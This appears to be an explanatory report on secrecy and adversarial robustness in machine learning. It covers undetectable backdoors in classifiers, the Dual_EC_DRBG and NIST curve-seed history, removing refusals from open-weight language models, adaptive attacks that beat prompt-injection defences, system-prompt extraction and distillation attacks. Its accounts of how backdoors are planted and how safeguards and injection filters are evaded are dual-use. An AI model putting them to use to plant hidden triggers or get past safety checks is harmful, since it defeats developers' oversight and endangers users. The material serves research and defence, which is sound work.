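π* = argmax_π min_{m ∈ M} J(π, m)

Suppose a supply convoy can take three routes, and its planner has two models of where the rival will set an ambush. The numbers are the value of the supplies that arrive.

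| Route | Ambush on north road | Ambush on south road | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| North road | 2 | 10 | 2 |
| South road | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| Mountain pass | 6 | 6 | 6 |

A planner that trusted only the first model would take the south road, expecting 9, and would get 1 if the second model was right. The worst-case planner takes the pass and gets 6 either way. A rival can't reduce that result by reading both models and the plan, just as an opponent gains almost nothing by reading Cepheus's strategy. The result is guaranteed to be at least the worst-case value as long as reality matches some model in the set.

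For plans with many steps, the usual method applies the same rule at each step:

V(s) = max_a min_{p ∈ P(s,a)} [r(s,a) + γ Σ p(s′)V(s′)]

Here r is the immediate reward for action a, P(s,a) is the set of probabilities the planner allows for the next situation s′, and γ is a number below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. The least favourable probabilities can differ from one step to the next, so the plan may be more cautious than any single model would justify.

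A larger set of models protects against more possibilities but lowers the guaranteed value. If the planner added a model in which the rival blocks every route, every plan would have a worst case of zero and the method would give no reason to prefer any of them, so the owner has to leave some models out.

A rival who reads the set learns what the owner left out. In the example, the rival would see that the planner considers ambushes only on the two roads, and would lay mines in the pass. The convoy would then get nothing instead of the calculated 6. The plan is already prepared for everything in the set, so a rival who has read it has reason to choose an attack outside it. A no-limit poker program that had learned only a few bet sizes had the same problem when its opponent used others.

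Using several models helps little if they share an error. A cautious Go program could take the lowest estimate of its chance of winning from KataGo, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, but all three misjudge circular groups of stones, so even the lowest estimate might be far too high. Adding a network trained on circular positions would help with the variations it had learned, but Tseng and colleagues' adversaries kept finding others.

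## Secret keys and hidden backdoors in models open to inspection

KataGo's developers publish its networks and training history, so unlike the user of a cipher, who has the key, they have no secret that an attacker lacks. In *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks*, Taran, Rezaeifar and Voloshynovskiy (2018) cited Kerckhoffs and tried to give image classifiers a key too.

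The key is an order for shuffling a picture's pixels. The owner shuffles every training picture in that order, trains an ordinary network on the results, and shuffles each new picture the same way before classifying it. Each picture has 784 pixels, which can be shuffled into about 10¹⁹³⁰ orders, so nobody could find the right one by guessing.

Taran and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the network's architecture, the shuffling method and the training pictures, and can see the label the system gives any picture. The attacker doesn't have the key and can't see inside the running system, which the owner keeps on a protected server or chip. The table shows error rates, in percent, on 1,000 pictures of handwritten digits and 1,000 of clothing.

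| Pictures | Attack | Ordinary, unaltered | Ordinary, attacked | Keyed, unaltered | Keyed, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | One gradient step | 1.0 | 92.1 | 1.4 | 18.0 |
| Digits | Carlini–Wagner | 1.0 | 100 | 3.0 | 9–15 |
| Clothing | One gradient step | 8.6 | 60.6 | 11.2 | 27.5 |
| Clothing | Carlini–Wagner | 7.5 | 100 | 11.5 | 12–13 |

The key lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures by at most 4 points and removed most of the damage from the attacks. But the Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest change that fools a network, did less harm to the keyed classifier than the crude one-step attack. This is probably because Taran and colleagues prepared the altered pictures on the unprotected network, and tiny changes fitted to one network often fail on another. If so, they tested an attacker who ignored the defence. They also left testing of attacks that don't need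 gradients to later work, though someone who can query the system could use those attacks without the key.

Later designers tried harder to break their own defences. *Encryption Inspired Adversarial Defense for Visual Classification* (2020) describes a version that shuffles pixels only within small blocks, in the same order in every block. Shuffling within blocks allows far fewer keys, about 2 × 10¹³ for a block of 16 pixels. The simulated attacker guessed a key, shuffled the picture with it, ran the usual gradient attack and then reversed the shuffle. In *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020), the simulated attackers also averaged over 30 keys and trained a substitute network under a key of their own. The designers reported that the defence held.

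These results are weak evidence because the designers ran all the tests themselves. Most of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke had passed their designers' adaptive attacks, and random resizing looked safe until Athalye and colleagues attacked it. A fixed key may do somewhat better than random resizing, because the network trains on one arrangement of pixels and its errors may depend on that arrangement. But an attacker has unlimited time to study a fixed key, and the owner can't change it without retraining the network. It therefore fails half of Carlini and colleagues' test for a legitimate secret.

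The defence also falls short of Kerckhoffs's standard because the weights have to stay secret as well as the key. Suppose an inspector has the weights and can see the scores that the running system gives to any picture. The inspector starts with a uniformly grey picture, which looks the same however the system shuffles it, then brightens one pixel and uses the weights to calculate which of the 784 positions would produce the resulting change in scores. Repeating this for each pixel reveals the whole key.

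### A backdoor that only its owner can open

The owner of a model can also use a secret key against the people who inspect it. A *backdoor* is hidden behaviour that only someone who knows a secret trigger can set off. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The bank tests the classifier on past applications and finds it accurate. But the company has kept a key that it can use to get any application approved by altering a few digits, and it sells this service to applicants.

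Goldwasser and colleagues call a backdoor undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the backdoored model from an honestly trained one. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. They prove that backdoors can be undetectable to inspectors who can only query the model and, in a separate result for some simple networks, to inspectors who can read all of it.

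The backdoor that can't be found by querying the model uses a *digital signature*, a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given message but that anyone can check with the matching public key. The company adds a signature checker to the network alongside the ordinary classifier. The checker treats part of each input as a message and the rest as a possible signature, and it overrides the classifier if the signature is valid.

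A common kind of digital signature is 512 bits long. In a CIFAR-10 picture, it could replace the last binary digit of 512 of the 3,072 brightness values, and the rest of the picture would be the message it signs. No value would change by more than one step out of 255.

This works on any classifier, provided that one-way functions exist. Someone without the key can't find even one input on which the backdoored model differs from the original, however many queries they make and even if they have the weights. Seeing some triggered inputs doesn't help them make new ones. But the checker is in the weights, and Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) note in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* that an inspector who can read the weights will easily find it. The inspector would then know that the model has a backdoor but still couldn't use it.

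### Hiding a backdoor from someone who has the weights

The stronger result concerns a method called random Fourier features, which trains a network with one hidden layer. The network's answer for an input x is

h(x) = sign( Σᵢ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)) )

The developer draws the numbers in each gᵢ at random from a normal distribution, draws bᵢ at random too, and trains only the weights wᵢ. To plant a backdoor, the developer picks a secret vector s and draws each gᵢ from a slightly different distribution, in which gᵢ·s is always very close to a whole number plus a half. The developer then draws bᵢ and trains the weights as usual.

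Adding s to the input triggers the backdoor. Suppose gᵢ·x + bᵢ = 0.10 for some input x, so the cosine term is cos(2π · 0.10) ≈ 0.81. If gᵢ·s = 3.5, adding s raises the total to 3.60 and changes the cosine to −0.81. Every other term in the sum also changes sign, so the answer flips.

An inspector who knew s could easily spot the backdoor, because the vectors gᵢ lie in evenly spaced layers at right angles to s, which cryptographers call "Gaussian pancakes". In every direction perpendicular to s, the vectors look normal. Finding the one odd direction in a space with many dimensions is a problem called *continuous learning with errors*. Other researchers had proved that an efficient way to tell such vectors from normal ones would give an efficient quantum algorithm for certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points. Cryptographers believe those problems are hard even for quantum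 computers, and base new encryption standards on them. If they are right, an inspector may have the weights, the training data and even the random numbers, and still have no efficient way to detect the backdoor.

Goldwasser and colleagues sketch a similar backdoor for another type of one-layer network, in which the random weights vary slightly more along a secret direction. It depends on the hardness of a different problem, sparse principal component analysis. Eggen and colleagues point out that this guarantee is weaker than cryptographers usually require. The inspector's advantage over guessing shrinks towards zero as the network grows, but more slowly than for a good cipher.

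A single use can expose the vector s, unlike a signing key, because an observer who has both the original input and the triggered one can subtract them to get s.

Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) built the backdoor with ordinary Python libraries in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*. With 64 input numbers and 1,200 random features, the backdoored model was 68.8 percent accurate and an honest one 68.4 percent. Adding the secret vector s to the input flipped 87 percent of answers, and over 99 percent when they made gᵢ·s closer to a half-integer. A random vector of the same kind flipped about half, as expected by chance. Six standard statistical tests did not detect the backdoor.

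This shows that the backdoor is easy to build, but it barely tests whether anyone could find it. Collins and colleagues warn that the hardness proof concerns what happens as the dimensions grow, and that they didn't choose their sizes to be secure. They compared the models using general-purpose tests, not an attack designed to find the secret direction. They also mention that someone who logs the model's inputs might notice the same offset recurring in otherwise unrelated ones.

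### What the proofs don't cover

Goldwasser and colleagues proved their stronger result only for networks with a single hidden layer of random weights that training doesn't change. Today's large models have many layers, and training adjusts nearly all their weights. The researchers also left open whether such a backdoor would survive further training.

It is also unclear how much advantage that backdoor gives its owner. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa report in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) that someone without the key can efficiently find adversarial examples at least as good as those the backdoor provides. An inspector who can't detect the backdoor can therefore still find out that the model is vulnerable to such examples.

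Bogdanov and colleagues built a backdoor that gives its owner an advantage in networks with many layers. The first layer must be a frozen random matrix that compresses n input numbers into m, and the later layers must neither stretch nor shrink differences too much. The developer plants a secret vector z such that the network gives almost the same output for an input x and for x + z, although the two inputs are quite different. In a face-recognition system, such a backdoor might make two people look alike. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, finding such different inputs with outputs this close is infeasible without z, and the owner's advantage grows exponentially with n/m.

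Even an inspector with unlimited computing power couldn't reliably detect this backdoor, because the backdoored and honest models have nearly the same probability distribution, differing by at most about √(m/n), ignoring smaller factors. The existence of a close pair doesn't prove tampering, since honest networks of this type also contain such pairs, though they are too hard for anyone to find.

Two groups have extended the idea to the image classifiers people use, with weaker guarantees. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, altered the last layers of trained networks and masked the change with random noise. The trigger worked on more than 93 percent of CIFAR-10 pictures, the changes lowered accuracy by 1.5 to 8.5 points, and three published detectors did little better than guessing. The paper also proves that a backdoored model is hard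 to tell from a clean one, but the clean model in the proof has random noise added to its weights too. Eggen and colleagues object that ordinary training doesn't produce such a model. The noise itself might give an inspector reason to be suspicious.

Eggen and colleagues instead strengthened a direction the network had already learned for telling two classes apart. None of five standard defences defeated their backdoor without also making the model unusable. They conjecture that nobody can detect the backdoor in practice, but haven't proved this.

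For language models, the strongest theoretical backdoor construction relies on *indistinguishability obfuscation*, a technique for hiding how a program works. Bogdanov and colleagues describe it as far from practical. Even the models without a backdoor in that construction must contain obfuscated circuits, which would look odd in a real model. Eggen and colleagues also mention a backdoor in transformer language models that nobody can trigger without the key, even with access to the weights, though an inspector might still notice it.

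Less sophisticated backdoors are easier to find. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites a Microsoft scanner that flagged 36 of 41 language models with planted backdoors and none of 13 clean ones. The models had up to 14 billion weights, and the backdoors produced a fixed output when a fixed trigger appeared. The scanner isn't guaranteed to work on larger models or on triggers that depend on context. A state with good cryptographers would probably avoid backdoors that the scanner can detect.

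### Removing a backdoor without finding it

An inspector could try to disable a backdoor without finding it, for example by training the model further. But Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a developer can rewrite any network so that it computes the same function and further training by gradient descent leaves it unchanged. Choudhary and colleagues found that further training weakened their backdoor in some cases but not in others.

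Randomised smoothing, which takes a vote over the model's answers to noisy copies of the input, defends against a backdoor if the trigger is much smaller than the noise. A developer who knows the noise level can design a larger trigger. The developer can also corrupt the model's answers everywhere around a chosen input, which makes the vote stable but wrong.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) propose a different method in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, based on an old idea for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds two numbers modulo n but gives wrong answers on a random 15 percent of inputs. To add x and y, the user picks a random number u and uses the program to compute x + u and y − u and then to add the results. Each of the three steps is wrong 15 percent of the time, so the final answer is wrong at most 45 percent of the time. The user repeats this with new values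 of u and takes the most common answer. This works even if the program gets x + y wrong, because the user never asks for that sum directly.

A model with a backdoor is accurate on most inputs and wrong on a few that the attacker chooses. The user can avoid the backdoor by querying the model on several random inputs, each of which looks like an ordinary case, and calculating the answer to the real question from the replies, so the trigger never reaches the model. This method requires only queries and no assumptions about the model, so it works even on undetectable backdoors.

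Removing a backdoor this way requires the correct answers to follow a simple pattern that connects one input with others. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the method works when the correct answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial or a function from a class that includes shallow decision trees. Loan decisions might be close to one of these. Nobody knows such a pattern for recognising a tank in a photograph, and a neural network might be unnecessary if there were one.

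*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) models the problem as a game in which an attacker changes a function at one randomly chosen input and a defender must detect that input when it arrives. If an efficient algorithm can learn a class of functions from examples, an efficient defender exists for that class. For the class of all programs of moderate size, no efficient defender exists, assuming that indistinguishability obfuscation is possible. Large neural networks can represent such programs, so there is probably no efficient defence that works for every network. Defences may still be possible for particular kinds of network, or for backdoors planted in particular ways.

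### Where the numbers came from

Cryptographers have already faced public designs that might hide someone else's key. Dual_EC_DRBG was a random number generator that NIST, the US standards agency, published as a standard in 2006. Anyone could read the whole algorithm, including two constants, P and Q, which are points on an *elliptic curve*. Points on the curve can be added, and sP is the sum of s copies of P. Calculating sP is easy, but nobody knows a practical way to recover s from P and sP.

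The generator keeps a secret number s. It outputs most of the first coordinate of sQ, then takes the first coordinate of sP as its next secret number. Suppose the person who chose the constants first picked a number d and set P = dQ. Then

d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP

Someone who knows d can take one output, try the 65,536 possibilities for the 16 bits the generator withholds, and multiply each resulting point by d. One of the results gives the next secret number, and with it every later output. Such a d exists for any P and Q, so nobody could tell from the constants whether anyone knew it. According to *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves* (Cook, 2026), the US National Security Agency (NSA) inserted a backdoor. NIST withdrew the generator in 2014.

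The affair added to suspicion about the curves that NIST had standardised in 2000, which protect much of the web. The NSA had supplied a *seed* for each one, an arbitrary-looking string that a public procedure scrambles to produce the curve's parameters. The scrambling prevents anyone from choosing a curve directly, but someone who secretly knew how to break a small fraction of curves could have tried seeds until one gave a weak curve. *How to manipulate curve standards* (2015) treats seeds as evidence that a standard-setter presents to persuade the public to accept a curve, and estimates the cost of such sabotage. When the cryptographer Steve Weis asked NIST for its records on the seeds, the agency replied in 2019 that it had none, according to the correspondence in MuckRock's *Origin of FIPS 186-4 Elliptic Curves over Prime Field SEED Parameters*.

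The best available story about the NIST elliptic curve seeds was that Jerry Solinas, an NSA employee, had made them by scrambling a joke along the lines of "Give Bob and Jerry a raise". On 16 October 2026, Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) reported instead that the company's AI model Claude had traced the seeds to an ordinary random number generator started from the computer's clock. Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, wrote a separate program that reproduced them. The seed for P-256, the most widely used curve, comes from a clock reading of 01:52:34 on 16 August 1997.

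Valsorda, who had offered a reward for the answer three years earlier, explains why it settles most of the suspicion. The most worrying theory required a choice of about 2⁷⁰ possible seeds. Someone free to pick any second in 1997 or 1998, and any of the first 16 usable seeds after it, would have had only about 2³⁰, a trillion times fewer. That is too few to aim at a rare weakness. Nobody knows why the NSA skipped about half the usable seeds, but Valsorda's count allows for this.

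Cryptographers had studied the curves for more than 25 years and found nothing wrong, and most already trusted them. But no amount of study could show that the NSA hadn't been looking for a flaw that only it knew about. A procedure that anyone can rerun, and that left its operator few choices, largely ruled this out.

An inspector of a neural network needs the same kind of evidence about the random numbers used to make it. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the inspector could supply those numbers, that the developer could prove they came from a fair source, or that several parties could generate them jointly, so that one honest party is enough to keep them fair. The developer would also have to prove that training followed the agreed program. These measures would deal with a developer who only runs someone else's training program on rented computers. A state that designs its own system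 also chooses the data, the architecture and hundreds of settings, which gives it far more than 2³⁰ possibilities to search through. Goldwasser and colleagues leave that case open.

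## Language models with open weights, published safeguards or protective design

An inspector who receives a network's weights can change them as well as read them. This matters especially for language models, the systems behind chatbots, because developers train them to refuse dangerous requests, such as help with making a weapon. This behavior is stored in the weights, so anyone who downloads an *open-weight* model (one whose developer has published the weights) can try to remove it by *fine-tuning*, which means training the model a little further on new examples.

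### Safeguards in open weights

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a UK AI Security Institute finding that a few dozen examples and a few minutes are enough to remove a model's refusals. When a model runs only on its developer's servers, the developer can also watch for misuse and cut off users. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), whoever runs an open-weight model can switch such monitoring off.

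Researchers have tried to build refusals that survive fine-tuning. One design, TAR, is a version of adversarial training. At each stage the developers simulate a fine-tuning attack on the current model, measure how harmful the attacked version has become, and adjust the original weights to reduce that harm. Another design, SEAM, makes harmful fine-tuning damage the model. Let g_h be the gradient of the loss on harmful answers and g_b the gradient of the loss on ordinary tasks. An attacker who takes a small training step of size η to improve the harmful answers changes the loss on ordinary tasks by about

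−η (g_h · g_b)

SEAM trains a model's weights until the gradient for harmful tasks, g_h, and the gradient for ordinary tasks, g_b, point in roughly opposite directions. Their dot product g_h · g_b is then negative, so an attacker who trains the model to give better harmful answers also makes it worse at ordinary tasks.

Both designs assume that the attacker has to train the model. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, point out that a model usually contains a lot of harmful knowledge already, so the attacker only has to stop it from refusing. They tried two attacks that need little compute and no training. The stronger one edits the weights directly. The table shows the percentage of requests in one standard set for which this attack got a harmful answer from a Llama model with 8 billion weights.

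| Safeguard | No attack | Weights edited |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusal training | 13 | 85 |
| SEAM | 2 | 73 |
| TAR | 5 | 26 |

On two other sets of requests, the edit beat SEAM more than 90 percent of the time. These figures count a request as answered if any of 96 versions of the edit worked. A single version picked at random beat SEAM only 4 percent of the time, but the version that did best on a separate set of requests beat it 58 percent of the time. Someone who holds the weights can compare versions in private. Kuo and colleagues then trained models to resist this kind of editing, which lowered the attacks' success rates by only 10 to 20 percent.

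A broader test, *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), gave a similar result. The group, which includes Tseng and Pelrine from the Go studies, attacked 21 open-weight models in nine ways and tried 40 settings for each combination of model and attack. Five of the models had extra defences, including TAR. An attack counted only if the model kept at least 90 percent of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning, because a broken model is of little use to an attacker. The researchers scored harmful answers from 0 to 1 for how compliant, specific and convincing they were. Every model scored above 0.74 after at least one attack. Most of these models were small, with up to 8 billion weights, though the researchers also tested some with 32 and 70 billion.

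Hossain and colleagues also cite a review that compared designers' claims with outside tests. Designers often report that their safeguards survive thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, but outside testers have confirmed several hundred at most. Image defences also did worse in outside tests than their designers had claimed. An open-weight developer is in a worse position than the designer of an image defence, though, because people keep the copies they have downloaded and the developer can't repair them.

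Developers might do better to remove dangerous knowledge from a model than to train the model not to share it. The usual method, *unlearning*, often only hides the knowledge. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), researchers have undone leading versions of it by fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples. Developers can instead leave the dangerous material out of the training data, so there is nothing to restore. An attacker may still be able to supply the missing knowledge in a prompt or let the model search the web for it. Researchers haven't established how much worse a large model without the knowledge would then do than one that has it. A newer method, described in *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026), is meant to stop a released model from learning a chosen ability through later training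 while keeping it useful for other things.

Gomes argues that restricting open weights misses the real problem. He cites an experiment in which fine-tuning on ten examples, for less than 20 cents, undid the safety training of a closed OpenAI model. This was possible because OpenAI sold fine-tuning as a service. He also expects people who lose access to open models to move to providers with less oversight. His point about fine-tuning services is reasonable, but a company can check the examples its customers submit or stop selling the service, and it has no such control over weights it has published.

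### Published defences around closed models

Developers who keep their weights secret face two main threats from people who can only send text. In a *jailbreak*, a user words a request so that the model does something its developers forbade. In a *prompt injection*, an outsider hides instructions in something the model reads for the user, such as an email or a web page. The model receives the user's request and this material as one stream of text, and it often can't distinguish instructions from the rest.

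In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve defences against these threats, most of which were originally reported to keep attackers' success rates near zero. Citing Kerckhoffs, they assumed that the attacker knows the design and has plenty of computing power, and they adapted their attacks to each defence.

| Type of defence | Defences | Success of the adaptive attack |
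|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | 95% or more |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96–100% |
| A separate filter | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Above 90% |
| A separate filter | PIGuard | 71% |
| A hidden check | MELON | 95% |
| A hidden check | Data Sentinel | Beaten in every case |

The percentages come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the defences. More than 500 people also took part in an attack competition, and between them they succeeded in every scenario. On a subset of the scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69 percent of the time and the people 100 percent. Nasr and colleagues tested whether each defence could be broken, but didn't measure how hard that was. They still think filters are worth having, because filters stop careless attackers.

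Most of these attacks required only sending the model text and seeing its output. Nasr and colleagues found that attacks using gradients calculated from a language model's weights were slow and unreliable. With image classifiers, by contrast, access to the weights gave attackers a large advantage. Gradients are a poor guide for changing text because it can only change by whole words or pieces of words, while an image can be adjusted by tiny amounts in a helpful direction.

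Google keeps the details of Model Armor secret, but the attack succeeded more than 90 percent of the time. However, after each attempt the attackers saw the filter's verdict and confidence score, which a provider could hide.

Data Sentinel and MELON come closest to having a key because they rely on something the attacker isn't supposed to know. Data Sentinel gives a model a secret string and asks it to repeat the string while ignoring the incoming text. If the model fails, the system treats the text as an attack. Nasr and colleagues didn't need the string to find texts that left the model able to repeat it but changed what the model did in the real task. The model then performed the attacker's task with over 80 percent accuracy, about as well as an undefended model.

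MELON runs the model twice, once with the user's request and once with a harmless request to summarise the same material. If the model takes the same actions both times, such as sending the same email, MELON flags the material as containing hidden instructions. An attacker who didn't know about this check succeeded 76 percent of the time, and one who had read the paper and the code succeeded 95 percent of the time. Hiding the method therefore lowered the success rate by 19 percentage points, but most attacks still succeeded.

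An attacker who has a model's weights can gain more by learning about its training. In *Alignment Under Pressure*, Yang, Stevanoski and colleagues (2025) attacked two defences that train a model to ignore instructions hidden in the data it reads. They compared attackers who had only the finished weights with attackers who also had *checkpoints*, the intermediate versions that developers save during training. The table shows success rates in percent on ten prompts per row.

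| Defence | Model | Finished weights only | With checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| StruQ | Llama 3 | 10 | 100 |
| StruQ | Mistral | 60 | 100 |
| SecAlign | Llama 3 | 0 | 90 |
| SecAlign | Mistral | 30 | 100 |

Ten prompts give only a rough estimate, but the differences are large. Giving the attackers without checkpoints the same computing budget didn't help them, so the extra information explains the gap. A single piece of text also defeated SecAlign on 79 of 198 new prompts. The current version of the paper, *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users*, notes that real attackers don't have the checkpoints and recommends that developers use them to test defences before release. Someone without the checkpoints might still find the same weaknesses another way.

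The attackers who beat KataGo also began with its earlier versions, which its developers had published. An inspection that covered a model's training history could therefore give a rival a more effective attack than one limited to the finished weights.

Closed models from the largest companies are harder to attack. *Adaptive Adversaries*, by Jain, Hartmann and Li, used language models to attack *agents*, systems that carry out tasks with tools such as email, in 21 scenarios. The attackers could only send text and read the responses. They succeeded 0 to 1 percent of the time on the first attempt, and 8.3 to 19 percent of the time when they had 15 rounds and could adjust after each response. Fifteen independent attempts with a 1 percent chance each would succeed at least once about 14 percent of the time, so repetition alone might explain much of the increase. Results varied widely between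 scenarios. Claude Opus 4.6 resisted attacks slightly better than GPT-5.4 overall, but in one scenario attacks succeeded 60 percent of the time against Claude Opus 4.6 and only 7 percent of the time against GPT-5.4.

Companies also put several layers of filters around their models, and may publish the general method while keeping the filters' weights secret. *STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues) notes that Anthropic protects Claude Opus 4 this way and that outsiders had done little to test such systems. Some evidence comes from real attackers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that the Chinese company Zhipu tried to use Claude Fable to train its own model in cyberattack skills, gave up because of Fable's stronger safeguards, and got answers from an older Claude model and another company's model instead. Anthropic is describing its own product here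 and can only report the misuse it detected.

### Copying a closed model through its answers

Keeping the weights secret protects a model only if outsiders can't reconstruct it from its answers. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020) compares this reconstruction to breaking a cipher. A cipher encrypts a message x as E_k(x), and its designers make sure that nobody can work out the key k, even by choosing many messages and seeing how each is encrypted. A neural network turns an input x into f_θ(x), where θ stands for the weights, but its designers aim for accurate answers and don't try to hide θ. For example, if a very simple model computes 3a + 2b + 1 from two inputs a and b, its answers to (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) are 1, 4 and 3, which are enough to reveal all three numbers in the formula.

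Many real networks are made of a large number of linear pieces like this one. Carlini and colleagues copied a network with 100,000 weights in under an hour, using about 3 million queries. The copy's answers were always within about 0.00000003 of the original's. But the researchers knew the architecture and saw each answer at full precision, which a commercial service would seldom allow.

Outsiders have recovered only parts of large language models. In *Stealing part of a production language model* (2024), Carlini et al. report extracting one complete layer from each of two OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, for under $20 using ordinary paid access. They estimated that extracting the same layer of GPT-3.5-turbo would cost under $2,000.

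A competitor who wants a model's abilities doesn't need its exact weights. In *distillation*, developers train a "student" model to imitate the answers of a stronger "teacher". Companies routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) of secretly collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. By September, Anthropic had identified campaigns by seven Chinese companies. It attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone.

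The US government has made similar accusations. In a joint advisory that September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) named six companies and called distillation the core of their development strategy. Later that month, OpenAI accused Moonshot, one of the six, of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026). China has threatened countermeasures if the United States tries to constrain Chinese AI models, according to Martindale (2026).

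A distilled model doesn't inherit the teacher's safeguards. Anthropic also found in its own experiments that a distilled model can gain dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when few of the training exchanges concern those subjects, because it learns to reason better in general. Attackers might also use a distilled model as a close substitute for the original when preparing attacks.

Withholding a model from the public seems to be the most effective protection against distillation. Anthropic has seen no distillation attempts against its Mythos models, which aren't generally available. For its commercially available models, it looks for networks of linked accounts, blocks suspicious requests and shows users a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the full text. One company sent over twelve thousand test requests, each trying a different way to extract the full reasoning. Most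 failed, but the company then scaled up the methods that worked.

Altering a model's answers has a poor record. *DistillGuard* (2026) concludes that defences of this kind generally don't prevent distillation, partly because a copier's question looks just like a customer's. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) found that the same defence can look effective or ineffective depending on how many queries the copier can make and how much other data the copier has. Designers have also tended to test the copied model straight after distillation, but real copiers would probably train it further by reinforcement learning, in which the model practises on problems with checkable answers. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that ignoring this step gives defenders a false sense of security.

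The US advisory nevertheless recommends subtly altering the answers that suspected copiers receive. This works only as long as the copiers don't notice, and according to the advisory, Chinese companies have sophisticated methods for detecting such countermeasures.

### Publishing the objective

OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution are public documents that describe in plain language how each company wants its models to behave. An attacker could read them to learn which justifications a model should accept or whose instructions it should put first.

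There is little direct evidence that publishing a statement of how a model should behave helps attackers. A good test would compare attacks on the same model by people who had read the statement and people who hadn't. Nasr and colleagues made that kind of comparison for MELON, but MELON is a defence mechanism, and a statement of intended behaviour reveals much less about how to defeat the model. Many of their successful attacks on defences trained against known attacks posed as instructions from the system's operator, which would exploit a model's ranking of whom to obey. But an automated search found this approach by trial and error, without using the statement.

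Instructions are also hard to keep secret. Companies often give a model a *system prompt*, hidden instructions that it receives before the user's first message. *Just Ask* (2026) describes automated agents that extracted these prompts from leading models through an ordinary chat service, without knowing the models' design or defences. The researchers judged an extraction by whether repeated attempts and different methods produced consistent text. Consistency doesn't prove that every word was right, but an owner who relies on hidden instructions should probably expect a determined user to learn roughly what they are.

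### Designs that expect the model to be fooled

Since attackers keep finding ways to fool language models, some designers have stopped relying on the model to resist them. Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind took this approach in CaMeL, a design for agents published in 2025. It builds on a 2023 proposal by the programmer Simon Willison to use two models, one that plans and acts and another that reads untrusted text.

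Suppose a user asks an assistant to pay the invoice in the plumber's latest email. According to the description in *CaMeLoT* (2026), CaMeL would handle the request as follows:

1. A *privileged* model reads the user's request but not the email. It writes a short program that finds the email, extracts the amount and the account number, and makes one payment.
2. An *interpreter*, which is ordinary software and not a neural network, runs the program line by line. Only the interpreter can use tools such as email or the bank.
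3. When the program needs something from the email, a *quarantined* model reads the text and returns the amount and the account number. This model can't use any tools.
4. The interpreter stores each value with tags that record where it came from and who may see it.
5. Before each use of a tool, the interpreter checks the tags against a security policy, which is a short piece of code. A policy might allow payments only to accounts that the user has entered, and so block an account number that came from an email.

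Suppose an attacker has hidden an instruction in the email to forward all the user's messages to a stranger. The instruction may control the quarantined model's output, but that model can only return values to the program, and the program has no line that forwards messages. Willison's two models would be enough to prevent this, but they wouldn't stop the attacker from substituting a different account number, because paying an account is part of the plan. CaMeL's tags and policies deal with that case.

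This protection doesn't depend on the quarantined model behaving well, so an attacker who has the weights of both models, the interpreter's code and the list of policies still can't add a step to the program. Randomised smoothing has a similar advantage, since its proof holds for any classifier. The system must still be able to identify which text comes from the user, so the user's password or other login credential has to stay secret, as the key does in Kerckhoffs's principle.

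The design makes an agent somewhat less useful. An agent that must write its whole plan before reading anything will struggle with a request such as "do whatever the email asks". *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes CaMeL as balancing security and usefulness well, and predicts that the loss of usefulness will shrink as models get better at writing programs. Someone also has to write the policies, and strict ones will block legitimate actions or require frequent confirmation from the user.

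CaMeL's guarantee covers which actions the agent takes and where data may go, but not whether the information is true. If the user asks for a summary of product reviews, a hidden instruction in one review can still distort the summary. CaMeL also treats the user's requests as trusted, so it does nothing against jailbreaks.

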